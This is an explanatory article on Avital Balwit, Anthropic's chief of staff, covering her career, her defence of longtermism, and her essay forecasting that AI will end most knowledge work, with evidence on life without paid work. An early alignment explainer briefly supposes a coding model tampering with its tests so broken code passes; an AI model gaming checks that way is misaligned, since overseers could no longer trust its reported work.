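# Avital Balwit's role at Anthropic and writing on AI, work and society

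## Balwit's career and the chief of staff's job at Anthropic

Avital Balwit is an American writer and former researcher who works as chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. She is best known outside the company for a 2024 essay, "My Last Five Years of Work", in which she writes that she expects AI to make most knowledge work obsolete and asks whether people could be happy without jobs. She has also written about how society should govern AI, once with the economist Anton Korinek.

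Anthropic describes itself on its *Announcements* page as an "AI safety and research company". Its main product is Claude, a large language model, meaning an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Further training turns the model into an assistant that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Anthropic is one of a handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time. Several of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every cognitive task people can.

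Alignment means making an AI system pursue its intended goals. This is hard because training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a coding model rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests and leave the program broken.

### Virginia and Oxford

Balwit comes from Portland, Oregon, and double-majored in political and social thought and in cognitive science at the University of Virginia. In November 2020, during her fourth year, she won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for two years of graduate study at Oxford. She was one of 32 Americans chosen from 953 applicants, according to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Fourth Year Jefferson Scholar selected to receive a Rhodes Scholarship* (2020).

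At that point, Balwit planned a career in government. She told the University of Virginia for its article *Avital Balwit, UVA's 55th Rhodes Scholar, Seeks to Prevent 'Existential Risk'* that she hoped to take a BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy, focusing on existential risks, the catastrophes that could end the human race. She then planned to go to law school, work as a legislative aide, and eventually become a diplomat or elected official. Korinek, who taught economics at Virginia, said Balwit also wanted to work on whether advanced AI would bring vast prosperity or mass unemployment that destroyed most people's livelihoods. She published an essay on roughly that subject three and a half years later.

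She also hoped to work with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 and ran it until Oxford closed it in April 2024, after the philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising for several years. Its philosophers and scientists studied questions that few other academics treated as a field: how likely humanity is to destroy itself, what engineered pandemics might do, what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people, and how much the living owe to future generations.

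The *Contributors* page of Asterisk magazine lists Balwit as a former research scholar at the institute. According to an unsigned digest of her personal website, *VIP VIP Avital Balwit* (2025), she studied transformative AI there, roughly AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The digest also mentions freelance work and a good deal of creative writing, including short stories in *The Massachusetts Review* and *Prairie Fire* and a children's book about how octopuses think. These details are secondhand, but Balwit also mentions the freelancing in her 2024 essay, where she writes that language models have arguably made her old ability to write 2,000 words an hour obsolete.

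It is unclear whether she took the Oxford degree. Scholars chosen in late 2020 would ordinarily have studied from autumn 2021 to summer 2023, but by March 2022 Balwit was running a political campaign in Oregon. Asterisk says only that she "was selected for" the scholarship.

### The reply to critics of longtermism

Balwit's longest statement of her views from the Oxford period is *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* (Balwit, 2021), published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It defends longtermism, the position that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of the present. The case rests on the premises that people who do not yet exist matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that what we do now can affect how their lives go. *Response to recent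 criticisms of longtermism* responds to two essays for *Aeon* and *Current Affairs* by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, who had attacked longtermism, arguing that it belittles present suffering and could be used to excuse terrible acts.

Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four. Balwit answers, in part, that the original sentence begins "for standard utilitarians" and that Bostrom, who is not a utilitarian, was working out what follows from that view. She says she is not a utilitarian either.

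Balwit's main argument is that the "potential" longtermists mourn losing means the billions of people who would otherwise have lived, whereas Torres treated it as an abstraction. She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The suffering during the two wars is nearly the same, but the survivors of the first may rebuild, and in a few thousand years the world may be full of people again. After total extinction no one would ever live again, so the loss of the last 1% matters far more than its share of the deaths.

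In her account, lesser disasters still matter. Longtermists choose causes by how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, and they are deciding where the next dollar should go, not how society should divide all its money. When she wrote, governments and businesses were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate change, while spending on longtermist causes was around $200 million. She argues that one can want the world to spend much more on the climate and still put one's own money into preventing engineered pandemics.

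That is a decent reply to the charge of callousness, but she is less persuasive on the charge that longtermism could be used to justify harm. She cites papers in which longtermists themselves warn against trusting expected value too far, since a tiny probability multiplied by an astronomical payoff can appear to justify almost anything. She also notes how much weight they put on moral uncertainty. But she relies on their character too, writing that people drawn to longtermism give to charity, often avoid meat, and are "unusually careful not to cause harm". This is evidence about the people she knew in 2021, but it is weak evidence of what someone else with much more money might do with the same ideas.

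Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit had got almost everything wrong and was defending the views of her own boss. The second point is worth knowing, but it doesn't weaken Balwit's argument, because whether a sentence has been cut in half doesn't depend on who notices. Balwit posted the link to Torres's reply on the forum, without endorsing it, because Torres was not on the site at the time. She explained there that she had written her piece for people outside the movement who kept asking her about the two essays.

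Torres had called longtermism self-defeating, arguing that its adherents support the technologies most likely to kill everyone. Balwit agreed that the largest existential risks come from technology, including AI, and thought that many longtermists would slow its development if they could. She argued that they can't, because they are not the only ones deciding, so they do better to steer it by getting protective technologies built before dangerous ones and by working with the safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Anthropic, where she later took a job, justifies its own existence in much the same way. Her 2021 piece does not address the obvious objection that everyone who joins the race to steer it also speeds it up.

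### A campaign and a fund

In 2022 Balwit managed Carrick Flynn's campaign for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's 6th district, a new US House seat. The local newspaper Willamette Week (2022) and the state's public broadcaster, OPB (2022), both quoted her as his campaign manager. She said Flynn was running because Congress needed people with the expertise to prevent another pandemic like Covid.

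The race drew attention mainly for the money spent on it. Outside groups had spent nearly $6 million supporting Flynn by early April, and Willamette Week reported that the cryptocurrency investor Sam Bankman-Fried was behind one of them, Protect Our Future. Such groups are not allowed to coordinate their spending with a candidate. When another group bought airtime for Flynn, Balwit told OPB that such purchases were "always a surprise for us". Flynn lost the primary on 17 May 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn* page.

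Bankman-Fried's money also funded Balwit's next documented job, which may have overlapped with the previous one. Her forum profile lists her at the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. *Future Fund June 2022 update* (Beckstead, 2022) describes the fund as making grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund opened to the public in late February 2022, shortly before Balwit began speaking for the Flynn campaign, but the date she joined is uncertain. In a forum comment, she defended the fund's offer of up to five $100,000 prizes for new blogs. Passing on a colleague's reasoning, she wrote that if a hundred people entered, each could expect about $5,000 for a year's part-time work, and the best might go on to write full-time.

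The fund operated publicly for less than nine months. FTX ran out of money in November 2022, and the fund's whole team resigned on the 10th (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Balwit, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and two colleagues signed the resignation letter. They wrote that they did not yet know exactly what had gone wrong, condemned any deception by FTX's leaders "in the strongest possible terms", and said the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

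Sam Bankman-Fried's case bears on the argument from character that Balwit had made eleven months before FTX collapsed. He was one of the biggest donors longtermism had ever had. People still dispute whether his philosophy had anything to do with the fraud, but the case shows that generosity and the right opinions about future generations are poor predictors of who will behave carefully.

### Chief of staff

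Balwit's first known post at Anthropic was communications lead, her title in *Asterisk*. She was chief of staff to the chief executive by the time *Palladium* magazine published her essay in 2024, so she joined the company and reached that position within about eighteen months after the Future Fund ended.

The job attracted little notice until June 2026, when Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang how he runs the company. Fore (2026), in *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*, reported for *Fortune* that Amodei manages only his chief of staff, while every other senior leader reports to his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president. This implies that she answers to the board rather than to her brother. Amodei called the arrangement "incredibly freeing" and said that he works no less than other bosses. He gave the company's negotiations with the Pentagon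 over AI safety as an example of what fills his time.

It is unusual for the chief executive of a company as large as Anthropic to have only one direct report. Anthropic had 2,300 employees at the end of 2025 and a valuation of $965 billion by June 2026, and in November it began marketing its shares to investors before a stock market listing. The average chief executive manages about ten people directly, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia manages roughly sixty. Eric Y. Lee, a management scholar at Texas A&M University who made clear that he was guessing from outside the company, suggested to Fore that Anthropic can operate with one because its top team has fewer roles and levels than Nvidia's.

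Fore writes that Amodei has managed one person "all this time", which would make the arrangement long-standing, but gives no starting date. If Fore is right, someone else must have held the post at first, because Balwit worked for the Future Fund until late 2022 and then in communications. The *Fortune* article does not name her, but the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), known in English as QbitAI, named her the same month. That is the latest dated confirmation that she holds the job.

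QbitAI went further and called her the point of contact between Dario Amodei and the entire executive team. She may well be, since a person who sees the chief executive every day, and perhaps prepares his meetings and drafts, can have a lot of influence on what reaches him and in what form. But this is an inference from the organisation chart, which also gives reason to doubt grander claims about her role. The executives report to the president, Daniela Amodei, so if anyone at Anthropic is second in command, it is she. Being the chief executive's only direct report does not mean that Balwit has anyone reporting to her.

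Anthropic has not published a description of Balwit's duties. The closest available description is an advertisement for a different post, Anthropic's *Chief of Staff, National Security Policy*, in which the chief of staff handles the daily management of a team while its head deals with outsiders, sets strategy and makes the final decisions. Amodei probably keeps the same authority in Balwit's case, since a chief of staff nearly everywhere works on behalf of someone else who decides. Balwit probably does not have the management duties, because Amodei has no team of direct reports for her to manage.

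"My Last Five Years of Work" carries a note that Balwit is writing in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Anthropic, so its forecasts should not be attributed to the company. Her early access to Anthropic's models is a reason to take her expectations seriously. But she is not a disinterested observer, because she works beside the head of a company whose value depends on how much human work its models can do, and that is a reason to check her expectations against evidence from elsewhere.

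## Whether AI will soon end most knowledge work

In May 2024 *Palladium*, a magazine about governance, published Balwit's *My Last Five Years of Work*. She was 25, and opened by writing that "these next three years might be the last few years that I work". Each new version of Anthropic's model was more capable and more general than the last, and she expected the field to reach AGI soon. She thought AGI would make most knowledge work obsolete. Knowledge work here means paid work that consists mainly of reading, analysing, writing, coding or deciding.

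The essay's opening says three years, but its title says five. Alan D. Thompson, who writes about AI and keeps an archived copy headed *My last three years of work* (Balwit, 2024), notes that this was the original title. Three years from publication is May 2027, and five is May 2029. Balwit also writes in the essay that skilled manual workers can expect to work for "much longer than five more years", which suggests she expected desk workers to have roughly five. Palladium's author page now shows a second date, 21 July 2026, beside the original one, but it is unclear whether anyone edited the essay or only updated the website. Thompson last updated his copy in June 2026, and it matches the passages the press quoted in 2024 almost word for word, so it is probably close to the text as first published.

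The forecast is hard to score because Balwit says only what "might" happen to one person's career and gives no probability or share of jobs. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since been more specific. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or between early 2027 and early 2031.

Newspapers and websites mostly reported the three-year forecast. In *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left*, Royle (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that software development and contract law would be among the first jobs to go, whereas Balwit had written only that she could "see the beginnings" there. Business Insider's headline, *Gen Z Anthropic worker fears AI may replace her job* (2024), presented the forecast as a fear, although most of the essay is about whether people could be happy without jobs,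 and Balwit leans towards thinking they could. Aalborg University in Denmark sets the essay as required reading and asks students how Danish labour policy should adapt if AI automates more knowledge work.

### From better models to fewer jobs

Balwit begins with the inputs that improve AI models: more computing power, more and better data, and better algorithms. The improvement is predictable, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. In a well-known early version, from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%.

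Developers can plan around a law like that, but it describes errors in predicting text. Nobody has a formula for how much more of an accountant's job a model can do when its error falls by 11%. Predicting that continued improvement will soon let models do most desk work therefore requires judgement and watching what each new model can do. Balwit also accepts that progress may stop when the inputs run out, though she expects researchers to find more data and the models to generate some themselves.

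Balwit next argues that progress comes in jumps. She compares making a model to baking a cake. Developers mix the data and algorithms, bake them in a main training run that lasts months, and then add the frosting, a shorter round of training that adjusts the model's behaviour or sharpens a particular skill. Most of the capability comes from the main run, which nobody outside the company can see. So when models seem to have stopped improving, she writes, people should assume that the next one is still being trained.

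That is a useful warning against reading too much into a quiet six months, but it cannot show that any particular lull is temporary, because a real plateau would look the same until the next model came out. The analogy is also dated. Since 2024 developers have made large gains in the frosting stage, mainly by training models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. This supports her forecast, because it gave developers a second way to improve a model without baking a new one.

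The most important step in Balwit's argument is to compare a model with the person who would otherwise do the task, since what matters economically is which of them does it better. People who doubt that AI threatens their jobs often point out that it has not written a prizewinning book or patented an invention. Balwit replies that most workers haven't either.

In an invented example, the owner of a small online shop needs a page of text about a new kettle and has three ways to get the text.

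| Who writes the page | Price | What the page is worth to the shop | Gain to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading copywriter | $400 | $95 | −$305 |
| The shop's usual freelancer | $60 | $70 | $10 |
| A model, with a quick check by the owner | $8 | $60 | $52 |

The shop owner uses the model's page even though it is the worst of the three. The leading copywriter is far better, but the owner would never have hired her to write about a kettle. This is why Balwit thinks AI can displace a lot of people well before it is outstanding at anything. The comparison works less well where a rare mistake can do serious harm. If the model invents a safety certificate for the kettle, the shop could lose much more than it saved, and a measure of average quality would not reveal that risk. In tax or medicine, such mistakes can matter more than the price of the work.

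In 2024, another objection was that models could not yet write long stretches of code or do more than fairly basic mathematics on their own. By the same test, she took this more seriously than the objection about prizewinning books, because many ordinary workers can do these things. Models can now do both.

She expects AI to excel first at work that can be done remotely, such as copywriting, tax preparation and customer service, because it already consists of text and files passing through a computer. She expects regulated fields such as medicine and the civil service to keep people for longer, but in smaller numbers and working alongside AI. Electricians, plumbers, gardeners and hairdressers have more time because robotics is improving more slowly than software. Her last group is jobs where customers want a human even if a machine could do the work as well, such as counselling, looking after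 small children and leading a congregation.

She also concedes, in a point missing from the headlines, that if AI makes goods cheap enough, wages in the remaining occupations might support most people, with about as many of them working as now. This passage describes a huge move from offices into other jobs, rather than the end of work that the essay's title suggests. She leaves one difficulty unresolved, which is that millions of former office workers competing to become gardeners and carers would push down the wages they would depend on.

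### Arrival and diffusion

In a 2025 essay, "Career Advice from the AI Frontier", Balwit distinguishes the arrival of AI that can do most cognitive tasks from its diffusion, meaning its spread through firms and households. The two are easy to confuse in the earlier essay. She expects such AI to arrive within a few years but is much less sure how long diffusion will take.

In her advice to young workers, Balwit tries to allow for both. She tells them to compare models over time, because a task too hard for this year's model may not be for next year's. She also advises them to practise setting goals for AI systems and judging the results. She does this with many of her own emails and memos, and has become more of an editor-in-chief than a writer for them. Because one round of retraining may not last a career, she suggests shorter periods of education, repeated as needed. She recommends developing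 a recognisable point of view, since readers care who is speaking. She still writes some pieces without AI because the struggle helps her think.

New technologies can spread very slowly. The economist Paul David described in 1990 how American factories drew less than 5% of their mechanical power from electric motors around 1900 and took about two more decades to reach half. The motors worked, but owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor and changing nothing else. The large savings came when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, described a similar stage for AI when he told Fortune (2025) that businesses were still working out how to build the infrastructure that would make it pay.

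AI has some advantages over the electric motor. It runs over the internet connection that every office already has, and a system that could replace a remote worker would read the same messages and use the same software, so the firm would have little to redesign. Much of the disagreement about speed is about whether AI will be that kind of substitute or will remain a tool that firms must reorganise to use.

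The doubters' best reason for expecting AI to be a tool is that a job is more than a list of tasks. Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person* sorts knowledge work by how messy it is, from jobs built around one defined task to jobs that nobody could specify in advance, and advises the young to "take the messy job". Translating product manuals is near the tidy end. A hospital manager's job is messier. If the manager spends the morning on a budget and the afternoon calming two surgeons, a model that writes excellent budgets can do only the morning's work.

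The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in an essay discussed by the programmer Willison (2026). They argue that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of capability. Their test case is software engineering, where AI is unusually strong and faces few regulations. If engineers still have jobs, they reason, most other professions have even more protection. This is a good argument against a sudden collapse in employment, but it is weaker as a prediction, because software engineering still involves people for reasons that better models could remove, such as unreliable agents and unclear instructions.

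David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, is more hopeful. In "AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class", an essay for *Noema* magazine in February 2024, he argues that in modern economies many important decisions are reserved for a small number of expensively trained experts, and that AI could let more people make some of them. Nurse practitioners, nurses with extra training, already diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors once did. With good AI support they might do more. In Autor's account, workers still need foundational training, because someone has to notice when the AI's advice doesn't fit the patient.

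The kettle example shows where Autor and Balwit disagree. The table compares the model with a freelancer working alone, but she can use the model too. Suppose that with its help she writes a page worth $80 and charges $25, because it takes her less time. The shop now gains $55, slightly more than the $52 it would gain from the model alone, and she keeps the work, although she needs 2.4 times as many orders to earn what she did before. Now suppose a better model can write a page worth $80 on its own, still for $8, and she can improve the page only to $85. The shop gains $72 without her and $60 with her at her $25 price, so she would have to charge less than $13 to keep the work. Autor is right as long as a person adds more than they cost, but Balwit in effect predicts that this will soon stop being true in most desk work.

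### What AI can do in late 2026, and what has happened to jobs

Some of the most striking evidence of AI's capability comes from Anthropic, Balwit's employer. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported from the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing in October that Claude now writes about 90% of the company's code. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that an amended filing puts the share at over 90% of code contributions in September. It also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic benefits from impressive numbers, but it is legally liable for false statements in such a filing.

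The figures don't mean that Claude does 90% of the engineers' work. If it wrote exactly 90% of 45 times the old amount, the remaining 10% would still be four and a half times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. Code is now so much easier to produce that the company produces far more of it, and engineers increasingly spend their time directing and reviewing. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development may be a better guide to who is in charge. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate for Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervise the work.

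OpenAI has published similar measurements. In September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. A November follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports the main results for TechRadar in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without help, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

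Both sides can cite these numbers. The success rate doubled in seven months, from 23% in March to 46%. But a job involves many linked tasks. If a project required five such tasks in a row, and an agent had an independent 46% chance of completing each, it would finish the project unaided about 2% of the time. A person who steps in after each failure is therefore still very valuable.

Cost matters more here than it did for the kettle. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users used about $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, as much as a very well-paid employee, and for now OpenAI pays that on top of the researcher's salary.

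Outside the AI companies, the clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In 2025, Stanford economists used payroll records to track employment by age and occupation after generative AI came into wide use. Fortune reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others. These jobs included software development and customer service, both of which Balwit had named. Employment held steady or grew for older workers in the same occupations, and for nursing aides and others whose work is little exposed to AI.

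The pattern fits her order of jobs well, but AI may not be the whole cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people in the pandemic. The economists allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but this solves only part of the problem, because a firm that is short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it cuts back on other staff. The decline in customer service is harder to blame on the technology slump. The study also predates the agents of 2026, whose effect could be larger.

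Total employment was still growing strongly in the Stanford data, and Willison wrote in 2026 that the figures still did not support the idea of mass unemployment from AI. He points to New York, which since March 2025 has asked employers to tick a box on layoff notices if AI played a part. These notices are weak evidence, because a company may have good reasons not to tick the box.

If the three-year forecast means that most knowledge workers will be out of work by May 2027, it will almost certainly be wrong, since the data do not show mass unemployment from AI and only five months are left. As a forecast of what AI would be able to do, it looks much more accurate, and more so than most people expected in 2024. For the five-year forecast to come true, firms would have to hand whole jobs over to AI within the next two and a half years, which is possible if agents become reliable enough to work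 without someone stepping in after each failure.

The Stanford result suggests a problem with Balwit's advice that young people become editors of what AI produces. People usually learn to judge a contract or a program by first writing bad ones, and the entry-level jobs where they do this seem to be shrinking. Some employers have noticed this problem. IBM and Reddit plan to hire more beginners, according to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school. The accounting firm PwC, which had cut back its entry-level hiring, has recommitted to it in about a fifth of its office locations and now warns clients that a company that stops hiring young people risks "starving" itself of its future.

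## Whether people can live well without paid work

In *My Last Five Years of Work*, Balwit asks whether people could be at least as happy without jobs as they are now. She assumes that everyone can meet their financial needs through universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work) or other transfers, and admits that this assumption "may feel like cheating".

The assumption that people would not have to worry about money is a large one. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, and an accountant who used to earn $80,000 a year would still have $68,000 less. To prevent that, the payments would have to be much closer to people's old salaries, and people would have to trust that they would continue. Balwit notes that no government has adopted a plan for this. She also mentions that work helps keep politics stable, but does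 not discuss it further.

Trials of cash payments show only part of what such an income would do. The non-profit OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials, giving 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. People who received $1,000 worked only a little over an hour a week less than the others, so the trial is weak evidence about life without a job.

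### Why unemployment hurts

Balwit accepts that unemployment generally makes people sadder, sicker and more anxious, but she suspects that much of the harm comes from the way people lose work at present. They lose their income, feel ashamed because they think they ought to be working like everyone else, and face long, empty days that they may spend badly. A secure income would replace the lost pay, and the shame should fade if almost nobody worked. Any remaining harm would depend on how people used their time.

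Some evidence she doesn't mention supports her. The economist Andrew Clark found, in surveys that followed British households through the 1990s, that unemployment harmed people's wellbeing less when more of those around them were also out of work, especially among men.

Measuring the harm is difficult because people in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs and slower to find new ones. Farre, Fasani and Mueller (2018), in *Feeling Useless*, avoided this problem by studying the collapse of Spanish construction, which lost more than 60% of its jobs between 2007 and 2013. With losses that large, a healthy bricklayer was about as likely to lose his job as a depressed one. They divided the population into 204 groups by age, sex and province, and compared surveys from 2006 and 2011 to see whether health had worsened more in the groups that relied most on construction.

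Balwit reports that unemployment raised the chance of poor health by about 15% and the chance of a mental disorder by about a third, but these are the effects of a ten-percentage-point rise in a group's unemployment rate. For every hundred people, ten more were out of work and three more reported a mental disorder, in addition to the nine or so who would ordinarily have reported one. If all the harm fell on those who had lost their jobs, about three in ten of them had a disorder because of it, which is about ten times the effect a reader would infer from Balwit's essay. Farre and colleagues concluded, however, that most of the damage was moderate.

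Farre and colleagues' explanation for such a large effect fits poorly with Balwit's argument. Many construction workers had little education and no training for other work, so they had almost no way back into employment. Farre and colleagues therefore expect the collapse of a whole industry to do more harm than the closure of a single workplace. The unemployed in their study were also less likely to feel that they were playing a useful part in things. If shame did most of the damage, the harm should have been fairly mild in the provinces where the unemployment rate rose by nearly 20 percentage points, because so many other people there were out of work too.

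Balwit could fairly reply that these people had lost their wages and spent years looking for jobs they needed. Farre and colleagues cite research suggesting that generous benefits may reduce the effect on health. A secure income and no expectation of working would end the hopeless search, but it is less clear whether they would also end the feeling of uselessness.

### Losing a job without blame

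To isolate the effect of shame, Balwit looks for people who lost work through no fault of their own. Her most encouraging case comes from Canada, where about 1.2 million people were on temporary layoff by April 2020. *A Forced Vacation?* (Schieman, Mai and colleagues, 2022) compared 309 of them with 2,860 people who were still working. After the researchers allowed for how each person had felt earlier, the laid-off group reported slightly less distress, a difference of 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In later interviews, many described the layoff as a break or a holiday. They had government payments or savings, and lockdown had left them little to spend money on.

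By May the difference had disappeared. People on layoff now reported more financial strain and less control over their lives than those in work, though still no more distress. In April, 80% of those on layoff had thought it at least somewhat likely that they would get their jobs back. The people still working were also an unusual comparison group, since many had heavier workloads and some risked infection. Balwit calls the study promising for unemployment caused by AI, but how people cope when they expect to be back at work by the summer is weak evidence of how they would cope if they expected never to work again.

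Factory closures are a better test because the jobs do not come back. In a partial layoff, a manager chooses who goes, but in a closure everyone loses their job, so closures should hurt less if shame matters. Brand, Levy and Gallo predicted this in *Effects of Layoffs and Plant Closings on Depression Among Older Workers* (2007). They followed 4,692 Americans who were aged 51 to 61 and in work in 1992, and asked them every two years about eight symptoms of depression. On average, a layoff added about 0.2 of a symptom and a closure about 0.3, the opposite of their prediction.

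The results for men fit the theory, since layoffs raised their depression and closures had no clear effect, but for women it was the other way round. Balwit notes that the researchers had no great explanation for this reversal. She still concludes from the closures and the pandemic that shame plays a part, and that people might therefore be happier if nearly everyone were out of work.

The women's result may be partly due to chance, because only 130 women in the sample had been through a closure and the effect became marginal once the researchers allowed for differences in education, health and other factors. A later American analysis, *Job displacement and subjective well-being*, found that layoffs and closures lowered women's wellbeing by similar amounts. That still doesn't support the theory, because layoffs should have been worse if blame did much of the damage.

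### Free time and retirement

Balwit has better evidence for her argument that people's happiness would depend on how they spent their time. The main study she uses is a 2021 paper by Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield. In time diaries from about 22,000 Americans, wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day and began to fall after about five. Some of the people with the most free time may have been ill or out of work, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked volunteers to imagine having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time a day for months. People expected to feel worse with seven hours than with three and a half, unless they spent the time with others or on something productive, such as exercise or a hobby.

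Balwit notes that imagining a life is weaker evidence than living it. Retired people have experience of living without paid work, with a lot of free time, usually an income, and no reason to be ashamed, but studies of them conflict. Balwit reports that Dhaval Dave, Inas Rashad and Jasmina Spasojevic, using American data from 1992 to 2005, found that retirement increased difficulties with moving about and daily tasks by 5–16% and illnesses by 5–6%, and worsened mental health by 6–9%. Much of this seemed to be because retired people exercised less and saw fewer people. The effects were milder for those who were married, stayed active or worked part-time.

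The French GAZEL study had a more positive result. It followed about 15,000 employees of the national gas and electricity company from seven years before retirement to seven years after. Retirement did not change their risk of major chronic diseases, but they became much less tired and had fewer symptoms of depression, particularly if they were already ill. Perhaps the French retirees had better pensions or had left more exhausting jobs. Both studies are consistent with Balwit's view that leisure can be good for people who use it well.

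But retired people have usually worked for decades first. They may feel that they have earned their leisure, and their neighbours probably agree, whereas a 25-year-old living on a basic income would have no such history. Many retired people also chose when to stop working, which people who lost their jobs to AI would not have done. *Involuntary Retirement and Depression Among Adults*, a review that pooled four studies with 14,604 participants, found a 31% higher risk of depression in people who had retired involuntarily than in those still employed. The link may partly run from depression to retirement, because the review also found that depressed people were more likely to retire involuntarily.

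Balwit also points out that working hours have fallen over the past 150 years and asks why anyone should assume that 40 a week is the right number. This is a good argument for a shorter week, but having no paid work at all may be different. In 2019 Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues studied about 70,000 British adults and found that people who went from having no job to working up to eight hours a week cut their risk of mental health problems by about 30%. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit. If that is right, most people could cut down to one day of work a week without much harm, but would be harmed by losing that last day. But the study did not hold income constant, so some of the benefit may have come from the wages.

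### Paying people to work, or just paying them

An experiment in Bangladesh did hold income constant. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar who were living in camps. Bangladesh does not allow them formal jobs, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks.

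| Group | What people did | Weekly pay | Gain in wellbeing over the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Answered a short weekly survey | 50 taka ($0.60) | none, by definition |
| Cash | Answered the same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) | 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Work | Answered the survey and worked about three days | 450 taka on average | 0.21 |

The job was to walk around the camp four times a day and record what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours. The wellbeing index combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, sociability, self-worth, stability and control over one's life. Work improved all of them, while cash clearly improved only life satisfaction, even though one week's payment was more than twice what the average refugee had in savings. After eight weeks, about two-thirds of the workers were willing to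 do another week without pay.

This is the best evidence against Balwit's optimism. Almost everyone in the camp was out of work and plainly not to blame for it, so there was little reason for shame. Yet the workers felt better than the people in the cash group, who received as much money. The clearest reason Hussam and colleagues found was that workers felt more valuable to their families. Company and the idea of helping the community seemed to matter little.

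Conditions in a refugee camp differ greatly from those in a rich country that pays everyone a comfortable income, and the researchers warn against assuming that their results would hold elsewhere. By their measure, 78% of the participants were depressed at the start, and restrictions on movement left them with little to do. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2021) reported that the benefits were concentrated among men, which may reflect a conservative community's expectations of men.

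The experiment also lacked a group that received the cash and did the same task as volunteers. If volunteers had gained as much as the workers, that would suggest people need something useful to do, but not necessarily a job. So many workers were willing to carry on unpaid that this seems at least partly true. It would be good news for Balwit, but a basic income alone would not be enough. Somebody would also have to organise useful activities, and AI would be able to do many of them better than people.

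### Doing things without being the best

Balwit answers that people already do many things that others do better. She dances ballet because she enjoys it, though she knows she will never be a leading dancer. She counsels friends, even if a therapist might be more skilful, because she sees value in being the one to do it. She writes partly because she thinks it makes her a better person. A well-known AI researcher told her that he was practising for life after AGI by taking up jiu-jitsu and surfing, though he was not particularly good at either.

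Balwit's strongest example is counselling a friend, because the friend wants her in particular and a more capable machine doesn't change that. Ballet is a less convincing example because she does it alongside a demanding job, and it might feel different if it were her main activity.

She also compares people without paid work to the landed gentry of early modern Europe, who filled their days with balls, hunting, letters and study and seem to have been happy enough. She wonders whether it is partly snobbery to worry that ordinary people would not know what to do with themselves. It probably is, but a society in which nobody works could give everyone the gentry's free time without giving them the gentry's high status, which depended on other people not having it.

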